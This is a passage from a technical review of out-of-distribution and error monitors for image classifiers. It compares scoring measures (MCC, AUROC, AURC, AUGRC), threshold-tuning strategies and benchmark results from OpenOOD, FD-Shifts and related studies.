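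The benchmark's attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses nearly the same arithmetic for the opposite purpose. It shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error on the true class.

### One decision, two scores

Ferreira and colleagues scored every monitor decision twice, once for detecting OOD data and once for preventing an error. Each pair in the table below gives the OOD score first and the error score second.

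| Image and prediction | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right | False positive / false positive | True negative / true negative |
| Ordinary, wrong | False positive / true positive | True negative / false negative |
| Altered, right | True positive / false positive | False negative / true negative |
| Altered, wrong | True positive / true positive | False negative / false negative |

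Novelty is an exception to the third row, because no prediction on an unknown class can be correct. Under both scorings, an alarm on such an image counts as a true positive and no alarm counts as a false negative. Without this rule, a justified alarm could be counted as a false one if the class numbers of two datasets happened to match.

To summarize the four counts, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, it is:

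MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that is wrong every time scores −1, and one whose alarms are unrelated to the target scores 0. Raising alarms more often doesn't by itself improve the score. A monitor that rejects 92% of all images at random catches 92% of the bad ones, but its expected coefficient is still about 0.

In the invented example with 1,000 road signs, the monitor's 135 rejections earn a score of 0.75 for spotting snowy images but only 0.29 for catching misread ones.

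Some algebra shows what drives the coefficient. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false alarm rate, p the share of inputs it should reject and q the share it does reject. Then:

MCC = (r − f) · √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

The coefficient is zero whenever recall equals the false alarm rate. It also depends on the mixture of inputs, as error recall does. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.80 if half the inputs should be rejected, but only 0.26 if one in a hundred should be.

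### Results by kind of shift

The coefficients for novelty were close to zero. This is the most worrying result for safety, because every new-class image the monitor accepts is an undetected error.

Under the FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 81% of the altered images, and Outside-the-Box raised false alarms on 92% of the normal ones. If half the images were altered, then by the formula above ODIN's coefficient could be at most 0.32, even if it never raised a false alarm, and Outside-the-Box's could be at most 0.20, even if it caught every altered image.

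The monitor never rejects an image used to build its boxes, but its false alarm rate is 92%, probably because it checks many coordinates and rejects an image that falls outside the training range in any one of them. If a new familiar image had a 1% chance of falling outside the range in each of 250 independent coordinates, the monitor would reject 92% of such images. Real coordinates are not independent, so this only illustrates how quickly small chances of rejection add up. The graded version by Yahiaoui and colleagues is appealing because it can accept an image with a few coordinates out of range.

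The best result was a coefficient of 0.81, for road signs under heavy snow. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would score about the same on an even mixture. The comparison with a random monitor is therefore fair for novelty but too harsh if applied to every kind of shift.

Every monitor made the system worse on ordinary data. The road-sign classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on its own and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor attached. A monitor can improve little on familiar images when the classifier is already accurate. If the classifier reads 9,600 of 10,000 signs correctly, a monitor that rejects 5% of those discards 480 correct readings, which is more than the 400 errors it could catch.

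A system with a lower score may still be at least as safe, because Ferreira and colleagues' measure weighs needless alarms and missed errors equally. In a car, ignoring one sign reading may be much safer than acting on a wrong speed limit. But a monitor that cancels a large share of correct readings would leave the car without sign information much of the time, and its designers would probably switch it off.

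### Problems with the numbers

At least one row of the results cannot be right as printed. For ALOOC on rotated CIFAR-10 images, the row lists no false alarms, a recall of 0.71 and a coefficient of 0.0. That coefficient means performance no better than chance, but a monitor with that recall and no false alarms would have a coefficient of 0.74 on an even mixture.

An extreme mixture could reduce this figure, but by the formula, the coefficient would round to 0.0 only if rotated images made up about 99.9% of the test. That is hard to reconcile with a design that mixes normal and altered images. The calculation for this row may have included no ordinary images, which would make the coefficient undefined, and common software prints 0 in that case. The 0.0 could also be a misprint. Either way, small differences between rows deserve little weight, although the large failures, such as the 81% and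 92%, don't depend on the coefficient.

The choice of classifier limits the results more seriously. ODIN and Outside-the-Box both use the LeNet's internal or output values, which are less informative when the network is weak. If its features barely separate cats from dogs, they are unlikely to separate either from an unknown animal. FGSM is also a single, simple attack that takes one step and is not designed to evade the monitor.

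Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds by rule of thumb. ODIN's 81% miss rate depends on both the quality of its score and the position of its threshold, and a single coefficient cannot separate the two. A score that ranks images well can still get a coefficient near zero if nearly all of them fall on the same side of the threshold. The results therefore show that these monitors failed as configured, which matters to anyone who would install them that way, but they do not show that the scores contained no useful information.

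### What newer benchmarks report

OpenOOD has been the field's main shared test since then. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) evaluated about 40 methods, using a ResNet-18 for the smaller datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The ResNet-18 classified 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images correctly. For tuning, they set aside OOD images that shared no classes with the test images.

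This responded to how people had tested ODIN and similar methods. As Zhang and colleagues note, the original work chose ODIN's settings on the test data. Some of its OOD images also contained artifacts that made them trivial to detect, and OpenOOD leaves those sets out.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much tuning on the test source can inflate a result. They scored each type of detector twice on the same test images, once after fitting it on other images from the same OOD source and once after fitting it only on images from the remaining OOD sources. On CIFAR-100, tuning a single constant on the test source raised AUROC by only 1.5 percentage points. A linear detector that used the network's whole feature vector reached an AUROC of 94.5% when fitted on the test source but 74.7% when fitted on the others, because most of the apparent gain came from recognizing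 the dataset. Tuning one constant on a designated validation set, as OpenOOD allows, caused no inflation. ODIN has only two settings, so the original tuning probably inflated its results modestly, and the easy test images may have inflated them more.

Under OpenOOD's rules, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9% for near-OOD images and 88.0% for far-OOD ones. On ImageNet-1K, the figures were 74.8% and 89.5%. All four figures are well above chance, so ODIN's score helps distinguish novel images from familiar ones. But the maximum softmax probability, which ODIN was supposed to improve on, did better on near-OOD images in all four of OpenOOD's standard benchmarks.

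The next table gives Yahiaoui and colleagues' results under OpenOOD's protocol, as the share of familiar images that a monitor must reject to catch 95% of OOD images. OpenOOD also calls this FPR95, but it treats OOD images as the positive class, so the figure here is a false alarm rate.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 31.7% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
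| ODIN | 76.2% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Graded boxes, weighted by class probability | 34.0% | 18.0% | 68.0% | 22.7% |

For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, these rates correspond to Matthews coefficients of about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.64 on an even mixture. This is an improvement from near zero, especially for the boxes, which now use several layers. But a monitor that rejects a third of familiar images would be hard to use in practice, and on ImageNet-1K the near-OOD figure is two thirds.

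No method can be relied on everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that no single method was best across datasets, and results also change with the type of network. ASH, which trims and rescales a network's features, had the best far-OOD AUROC of the tested methods on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, at 95.7%. Yahiaoui and colleagues list its AUROC with a Swin-T, a newer transformer network, as 44.6%, which is worse than guessing.

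OpenOOD's standard tests also leave out most of what Ferreira and colleagues tested, because they count only new classes as OOD and include no noisy, rotated or snowy versions of known classes. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes, and counted them as images that a method should accept. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K then fell by more than 10 points, with maximum softmax probability dropping from 76.0% to 60.8%. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) made the test harder by taking all the known-class images from shifted collections. In that test, ODIN's AUROC was 58.0%, compared with 80.1% for the best method.

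Better networks don't remove this conflict. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, gave better OOD detection than an ordinary supervised network in every comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Yet *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that DINOv2's features barely change under corruptions such as blur, because it was trained to ignore them. This is dangerous only if the classifier can't cope with the blur. *TASTE* (2026), which tested new datasets, corruptions and adversarial images, also found that detection varied substantially with the type of shift.

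For new classes, the strongest recent figures come from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They combined EVA02-L, a large network with 91.5% accuracy on corrected ImageNet labels, with 21 detectors. Each threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, so the false alarm rate was 5%. With the best detector for each collection, the share of new-class images that passed was:

| New-class images | Accepted by the best detector |
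|---|---:|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard, classes close to the known ones | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that had wrong labels. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators compared each image with similar ImageNet classes and kept it only if they could agree on a specific class outside ImageNet's thousand. These images share the style and origin of the familiar ones, so a detector cannot exploit a difference between collections. But each had already misled the people who built ImageNet, so the 65% miss rate should not be treated as typical.

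All four figures somewhat overstate how well the monitors perform, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector after seeing the results on each collection. An operator would have to choose one in advance.

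## Setting the alarm threshold for threats not seen in advance

Whoever installs a monitor has to choose a score and a threshold, usually before knowing which kind of shift will occur. Even a monitor with a good AUROC may miss nearly every error at the threshold in use.

### What the 95% rule leaves open

Setting the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs is still common practice, according to *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). When the monitor is meant to catch errors, the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions instead. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% but ignores the scores of wrong predictions, so error recall could be anything.

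Suppose that 100 correct predictions have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, where a higher score is more suspicious. The rule puts the threshold just above 95. The classifier then makes 100 errors in fog and another 100 in glare:

| Condition | Scores of the 100 errors | AUROC | False alarm rate | Error recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fog | 85 are above 100, 15 are below 1 | 85% | 5% | 85% |
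| Glare | All are between 85 and 86 | 85% | 5% | 0% |

In fog, 85 of the 100 errors score higher than every correct prediction, and the other 15 score higher than none. In glare, every error scores higher than 85 of the 100 correct predictions. The AUROC is 85% in both conditions, but the monitor catches most of the errors in fog and none of those in glare. A threshold of 85 would catch all the errors in glare, with 15 false alarms, but nobody would know to choose it without having seen some of those errors.

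Real scores behave similarly. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that process source code in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, then measured the share of shifted inputs that the monitor rejected. This share is OOD recall. They did not check which predictions were wrong, so it doesn't show how many errors the monitor caught.

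| Task | Shift | Score | AUROC | Shifted inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Classifying code | Different identifiers and other tokens | Mahalanobis distance | 66.3% | 15.3% |
| Generating code | Later period | Distance between input features | 67.6% | 22.6% |
| Generating code | Another programming language | Distance between input features | 68.4% | 39.6% |
| Searching for code | Different identifiers and other tokens | Match between query and code | 87.3% | 62.9% |

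The first three rows have almost the same AUROC, yet the share rejected ranges from 15% to 40%. Each figure is an average over several models or datasets, so individual cases probably vary more.

Across all the classification tasks, nine detectors rejected only 5.0% to 15.6% of shifted inputs, while random rejection would have caught 5%. The detectors' AUROC was only 50% to 66%, so their scores contained little information, and a different threshold could not have fixed that. Shi and colleagues take the low rejection rates as a sign that a high AUROC doesn't ensure reliable rejection, but the code-search result is better evidence, because there the AUROC was high and the monitor still accepted 37% of shifted inputs.

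A stricter limit on false alarms widens the gap. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) allowed a false alarm rate of only 1%, arguing that safety-critical devices cannot tolerate the higher rates common in research. One of their scores was entropy, which is high when the softmax probabilities are spread over many classes. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographed house numbers with an AUROC of 83.6%, but at the 1% limit it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers.

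The full monitor compares eight measurements of the input and the network with the ranges seen in normal operation. With those ranges fixed, it rejected 76.2% of images with severe contrast changes, 15.3% of foggy images and less than 6% of images with any other corruption. Contrast changes strongly affect one measurement, the spread of pixel values, whereas blur and noise slightly affect several.

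Even the false alarm rate may differ from the rate the threshold was set to produce. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector with a threshold set on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, because ordinary test data differed slightly from the training data. At that ratio, an intended rate of 5% becomes nearly 10%.

### Four ways to build a tuning set

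Dang and colleagues tested whether better tuning data leads to better thresholds for detecting classifier errors. They applied four scores (Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, maximum softmax probability and energy) to two network designs on three datasets, which made 24 monitors. They evaluated each monitor on nine threats of the same kinds as in the study of the perfect detector.

Each threat took a turn as the target, and the researchers tuned the threshold on four different sets:

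| Tuning set | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | Nobody knows what threat to expect |
| Ordinary data and the target threat | A safety analysis has identified the threat |
| Ordinary data and the eight other threats | Engineers collect generic threats and hope they help with a new one |
| Ordinary data and all nine threats | The generic collection happens to include the right threat |

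The test set always contained ordinary images and images of the target threat, none of which appeared in the tuning set. To choose a threshold, the researchers sorted the scores in the tuning set, tried a cut-off at every position and kept the one that did best on a chosen criterion.

Their first criterion was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If TP is the number of errors rejected, FP the number of correct predictions rejected and FN the number of errors accepted, then:

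F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In 116 of 864 runs, tuning the threshold to maximize F1 set it so low that the monitor rejected every test input. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between errors and correct predictions in the tuning sets. F1 doesn't count the correct predictions a monitor accepts, so rejecting everything still scores well when most tuning examples are errors. If b is the share of tuning examples that are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of b and an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). When b is 70%, that F1 is 0.82. A monitor that catches 70% of the errors and rejects 20% of the correct predictions is far more useful, but its F1 is only 0.78.

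A weak score has the same effect even when errors are rare. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that labeling every example positive maximizes expected F1 when the score is completely uninformative. For a monitor, this means rejecting every input. If the classifier gets a share b of inputs wrong and the monitor rejects a random share q, expected F1 is 2qb/(q + b), which rises until q reaches 1.

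Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to keep F1 but repeat examples of the rarer kind, errors or correct predictions, until the two were roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, or one minus the false alarm rate. Rejecting everything gives a specificity of 0 and so a g-mean of 0. The useful monitor in the example gets √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. The proportion of errors in the tuning set doesn't affect the g-mean, because recall depends only on errors and specificity only on correct predictions.

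Running all 864 combinations with both remedies produced 1,728 outcomes. Balanced F1 generally gave higher error recall, while the g-mean gave higher precision and fewer false alarms. This makes sense because balanced F1 still favors rejection somewhat, giving a monitor that rejects everything a score of 0.67 on an even mixture.

### Knowing the threat helps most

Thresholds performed best when tuned on ordinary data and the target threat. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning set made the results worse. With those eight included, removing the target made no significant difference, presumably because its examples were a small part of the mixture.

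When the target was unknown, tuning with generic threats worked better than tuning on ordinary data alone under balanced F1, but worse under the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better option under each criterion. Ordinary data tuned with the g-mean gave a higher g-mean on the test sets than generic threats tuned with balanced F1, with no significant difference in F1. They therefore recommend tuning on ordinary data with the g-mean when the threat is unknown.

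One example shows how the additional threats can mislead. The classifier was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the monitor used Mahalanobis distance, and the target threat was the FGSM attack. The AUROC was 84.8% throughout, because only the threshold changed.

| Tuning set | Criterion | Error recall | False alarm rate on correct predictions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary data | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
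| Ordinary data and FGSM | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary data and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary data | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary data and FGSM | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary data and other threats | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |

The share of errors that went undetected ranged from 3% to 39%. The other threats included unusual-looking images that the classifier still got right. These images had high distance scores, so the g-mean search raised the threshold to avoid rejecting them, which let many FGSM errors through. The other threats also included subtle changes that caused errors with low distance scores. Balanced F1 gives more weight to catching errors, so the search that used it lowered the threshold instead.

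Ordinary data alone did well here, probably because FGSM images closely resemble the originals, as Dang and colleagues note. They chose this case because it showed the largest differences among cases with an AUROC above 80%, so a typical gap would be smaller.

The recommended threshold also rejects many correct predictions. Judging from the precision figures for this example, about a quarter of the test predictions were errors. For every 1,000 predictions, the threshold chosen using ordinary data and the g-mean would miss 23 of about 252 errors and reject 239 of about 748 correct predictions. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor would reject only 37 correct predictions. Across the whole study, g-mean thresholds had higher error recall than the 95% rule with every tuning set, but also more false alarms. An operator who can't accept losing a third of correct predictions would need a stricter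 limit on false alarms, even if that lowers the g-mean.

The recommendation is also less firm than the p-values suggest. The tests compare ranks across 216 pairs of monitor and threat, so they show which tuning set tends to do better but not by how much, and the pairs share only three datasets. The g-mean also weights recall and specificity equally, so balanced F1 may be the better choice if a missed error is much worse than a needless alarm.

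### Results tuned on the threat under test

Some studies split their OOD data in half, tune the monitor on one half and test it on the other. Dang and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the target threat, and that one should not expect monitors to do as well against a threat nobody anticipated. If engineers had examples of the threat, they could often add them to the classifier's training data. Guérin and colleagues' comparison of six monitors also relied on knowing the threat.

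FPR95 has a similar problem when OOD inputs are treated as the positive class. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, sets each threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous cases under test and counts false alarms on normal ones. This is reasonable for comparing scores, but an operator can't set that threshold without examples of the anomaly.

Thresholds can also be unstable when the tuning data are ordinary. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined five systems for detecting attacks on computer networks, two of which set their thresholds from a random sample of validation data. Changing the sample moved recall by up to 70.4 percentage points. The paper recommends reporting the rule for selecting the threshold, the data used and the final threshold.

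Tuning on a known threat is reasonable when that threat is the one the system will face. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) automates this tuning for 19 monitors. The user supplies a network, ordinary data and a goal, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool then tries different settings by random search, grid search or gradient descent, and tests the result on separate images.

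The user still has to name the threat, and a monitor tuned for one threat may fail on another. In tests on handwritten digits, the GradNorm score was the best of the 19 at detecting random noise, with an AUROC of 89%. Its AUROC for digits with inverted colors was 0%, meaning that practically every inverted digit scored as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Any threshold that accepted the ordinary digits would also have accepted the inverted ones.

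Another option is to set the threshold while the system is running. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) takes the scores of each incoming batch and finds the cut-off that divides them into the two most compact groups. This needs no labels or advance knowledge of the threat. However, the method always finds a cut-off, even in a batch of only ordinary inputs, and the two groups need not correspond to right and wrong predictions.

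### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Instead of fixing the false alarm rate, an operator can set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier in four steps:

1. Fix up to 21 candidate thresholds for each score in advance.
2. Apply each threshold to labelled images kept out of training, and count the accepted predictions and the errors among them.
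3. Use those counts to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most images.

The bound is easiest to understand when there are no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of k accepted predictions all being right would be 0.95ᵏ. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and allowed a 5% chance that at least one of the bounds would be wrong, which leaves about 0.016% for each. 0.95ᵏ first falls below that level at k = 171. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, a threshold needs at least 171 accepted predictions if none are errors, and more if some are.

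With 1,000 labelled images and entropy as the score, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images, 15 of them misclassified, and the upper bound on the error rate among accepted images was 4.03%. On 10,000 test images it accepted 84.82%, and 2.05% of those were misclassified. It accepted 174 of the classifier's 708 errors, so it rejected 75% of the errors, along with 11% of the correct predictions.

This guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones, and *ShiftGuard* includes no tests under shift. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested similar guarantees when the source changes. They created six groups of artificial data and set the guarantees so that the error rate should exceed its limit in at most 10% of runs. When all six groups appeared in both the tuning and test data, the two tighter methods exceeded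 the limit in at most 1% of runs. When the methods were tuned on three groups and tested on the other three, they exceeded it in 9% to 30% of runs.

The damage was smaller in one of their tests on real data, detecting AI-generated images. With three image generators held out of tuning, the error rate exceeded its limit in at most 6% of runs, within the allowed 10%. But that is an average, and the results depended heavily on which generators were in the test set. With a 20% limit, the error rate never exceeded the limit when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, and always did when it contained all three.

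Zhou and Wang also tried a more cautious approach, calculating a threshold for each tuning group and using the strictest. On the artificial data with a 10% error limit, this reduced failures of the method Gogulapati used from 27% to 1% of runs, but it also reduced the share of inputs accepted from 62% to 2%.

Under shift, a guaranteed threshold may make a system abstain more often, but not always when it should. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studied conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to include the true one at a chosen rate. It set the thresholds on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. Under severe contrast changes, the set was empty for 76% of images, which amounts to abstaining. Under severe elastic distortion, which warps the image, only 16% of sets were empty, and 57% of images received a set of labels that did not include the right one.

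Extending a guarantee to new conditions requires information about those conditions. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping errors below a limit. They considered covariate shifts in which no kind of input becomes more common by more than a fixed factor. They proved that if an operator knows only this factor, no amount of data is enough for a certificate that works across all such shifts.

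The practical method needs unlabelled inputs from the new conditions and a model, fixed in advance, of how those conditions can differ from the old ones. Of 1,024 simulated settings, a version with exact knowledge of the shift certified 583, and the practical method certified 8. Neither issued a false certificate. On real questions about news articles, after tuning on another question-answering dataset, the practical method certified no threshold.

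## Ranking detectors by the errors they let through

An operator needs one threshold, but researchers comparing scores usually want a measure that covers every threshold. The AUROC does this, but it ignores how often the classifier is wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) proposes ranking all monitors by the errors that remain among accepted predictions, and introduces a benchmark for this called FD-Shifts. The maximum softmax probability did best overall, although other scores did better on new classes and on a few individual datasets.

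### Four fields with one aim

Jaeger and colleagues found four research fields that state the same goal, to stop classifiers from failing silently, but test their methods differently:

| Field | What its tests measure | Usual test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | How well a score ranks right predictions above wrong ones | Ordinary test images |
| OOD detection | How well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones | New classes |
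| Selective classification | The error rate among accepted predictions | Ordinary test images |
| Predictive uncertainty | How well the classifier's probabilities fit the true labels | Ordinary test images |

One of their three criticisms of these tests is that testing methods separately prevents competing methods from being compared. The measures in uncertainty research, for example, work only on probabilities, which rules out distance scores. These measures also mix ranking with calibration, which requires that predictions made with 80% confidence be right 80% of the time. A classifier that reported its average accuracy as its confidence in every prediction would be well calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for picking out errors.

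Another criticism is that researchers in each field test too few causes of error. For example, almost nobody had tested these scores on data from a new hospital or camera. The remaining criticism, which Guérin and colleagues made independently, is that OOD tests check whether an image is unfamiliar, while the stated purpose is to catch wrong predictions.

The separation of the fields also hides a problem with the AUROC for errors. Some monitors require changes to the classifier's training, such as an additional output or a different loss function, and these changes affect which images the classifier gets wrong. Each of these monitors is therefore scored on a different set of errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 images, and its confidence in those 10 is no different from its confidence in the rest. The AUROC is 50%. If a new training method causes 10 more errors, all with very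 low confidence, the AUROC rises to 75% because half of the errors are now easy to spot. Yet the classifier makes twice as many errors, and the original 10 are as hard to catch as before.

Reporting accuracy next to the AUROC would show this, but readers would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better ranking. Jaeger and colleagues wanted one number that combines both measures.

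### A risk-coverage curve by hand

They chose a measure from selective classification. Suppose that higher scores mean more confidence, and that the monitor accepts a prediction if its score is at least τ. Then:

coverage(τ) = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk(τ) = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the same definitions for a whole population, with probabilities in place of counts. Lowering τ raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it is the AURC, where lower values are better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this area as the plain average of the selective risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage.

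For example, suppose a classifier makes eight predictions, three of them wrong. Two monitors rank all eight by the confidence they assign, highest first. Monitor A places the errors first, seventh and eighth, while monitor B places them fourth, fifth and seventh.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | A: errors accepted | A: selective risk | B: errors accepted | B: selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
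| 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 100.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 1 | 25.0% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 1 | 20.0% | 2 | 40.0% |
| 6 | 75.0% | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 2 | 28.6% | 3 | 42.9% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 3 | 37.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| **Average (AURC)** | | | **38.9%** | | **22.3%** |

The code for FD-Shifts joins the points with straight lines, so its results differ slightly from this average. It also accepts predictions with tied scores together. An earlier program accepted them one by one in arbitrary order, and this added noise because many scores tie at exactly 0 or 1.

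### The weight of a confident error

By AURC, monitor B is far better than monitor A. Yet the two have the same AUROC, because each ranks a right prediction above a wrong one in 10 of the 15 possible pairs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Jaeger co-wrote the paper, so it partly corrects the earlier proposal.

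The weight comes from the denominator of selective risk. An error at rank t counts in every accepted set from size t up to n, and it makes up a larger share of the small sets. Its contribution to the AURC is:

(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)

With eight predictions, an error ranked first adds 34.0 percentage points, one ranked fifth adds 7.9, and one ranked last adds 1.6. Monitor A's single confident error therefore accounts for most of its 38.9%.

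This can reverse a comparison. Suppose system C's classifier gets four of the eight predictions wrong, and its monitor ranks those errors third, fourth, sixth and seventh. C makes more errors than A and ranks them less well, but its AURC is better, at 35.1%.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones:

generalized risk(τ) = wrong accepted predictions / all predictions

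Generalized risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong and the monitor accepts it, so it directly measures undetected errors. It equals the classifier's error rate multiplied by one minus error recall. In the invented example of 1,000 road signs, the monitor accepted 72 errors, so the generalized risk is 72/1,000, or 7.2%, compared with a selective risk of 8.3%.

Averaging this risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). An error at rank t now contributes (n − t + 1)/n², so its weight falls in equal steps from the top rank to the bottom.

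| System | Errors in 8 predictions | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 17.2% |
| B | 3 | 66.7% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| C | 4 | 62.5% | 35.1% | 25.0% |

A and B now tie, and C comes last. For a large test set, with accuracy a, Traub and colleagues show that:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term shrinks as the ranking improves, and the second depends only on accuracy. A perfect ranking leaves only the second term, and random scores give ½(1 − a). For a set as small as eight, the direct average is somewhat higher than the formula's result.

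The formula can be applied to the FD-Shifts comparison of ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet trains an additional network to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through the network 50 times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and averages the softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the better AUROC, 88.9% against 87.5%, but the dropout network was more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%. The formula gives an AUGRC of 5.7% for ConfidNet and 5.3% for dropout, so dropout lets fewer errors through. Dropout also has the better AURC. The original ConfidNet paper compared the AUROC for errors and reported that ConfidNet was better.

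The two measures can rank detectors differently. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Traub and colleagues compared a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network to abstain on doubtful inputs, with an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. The DeepGamblers system made 446 errors, and four very confident ones caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve. The most confident errors of both systems were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so part of the AURC penalty came from faults in the dataset.

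The AUGRC seems the better measure for comparing how many errors get through. But an operator who accepts only the most confident tenth of predictions should worry a great deal about a confident error, and Traub and colleagues themselves recommend selective risk once the threshold is fixed. Both averages also weight every level of coverage equally, including levels at which the system would reject nearly everything.

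### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and new classes

FD-Shifts tests each score on ordinary images and on several kinds of shift:

- Tissue slides from hospitals that supplied none of the training data (Camelyon17).
- Photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations (iWildCam).
- New varieties of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal (BREEDS, and CIFAR-100 grouped into broader classes).
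- CIFAR images with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of intensity.
- New classes, either from another image collection or from classes that the researchers had held out of training.

The researchers used small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They compared softmax, entropy and maximum-logit scores, with and without dropout, as well as ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor that learns a confidence value during training. For the transformer, they added Mahalanobis distance, then the leading method for out-of-distribution detection.

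The next table gives the AURC of five scores on the convolutional networks.

| Test | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wildlife, ordinary | 6.2% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Wildlife, new locations | 7.0% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| Tissue, ordinary | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Tissue, new hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% | 21.8% |
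| New varieties (BREEDS) | 17.5% | 17.3% | 18.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 53.3% | 54.6% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 32.1% | 31.8% | 27.0% | 28.5% | 29.1% |

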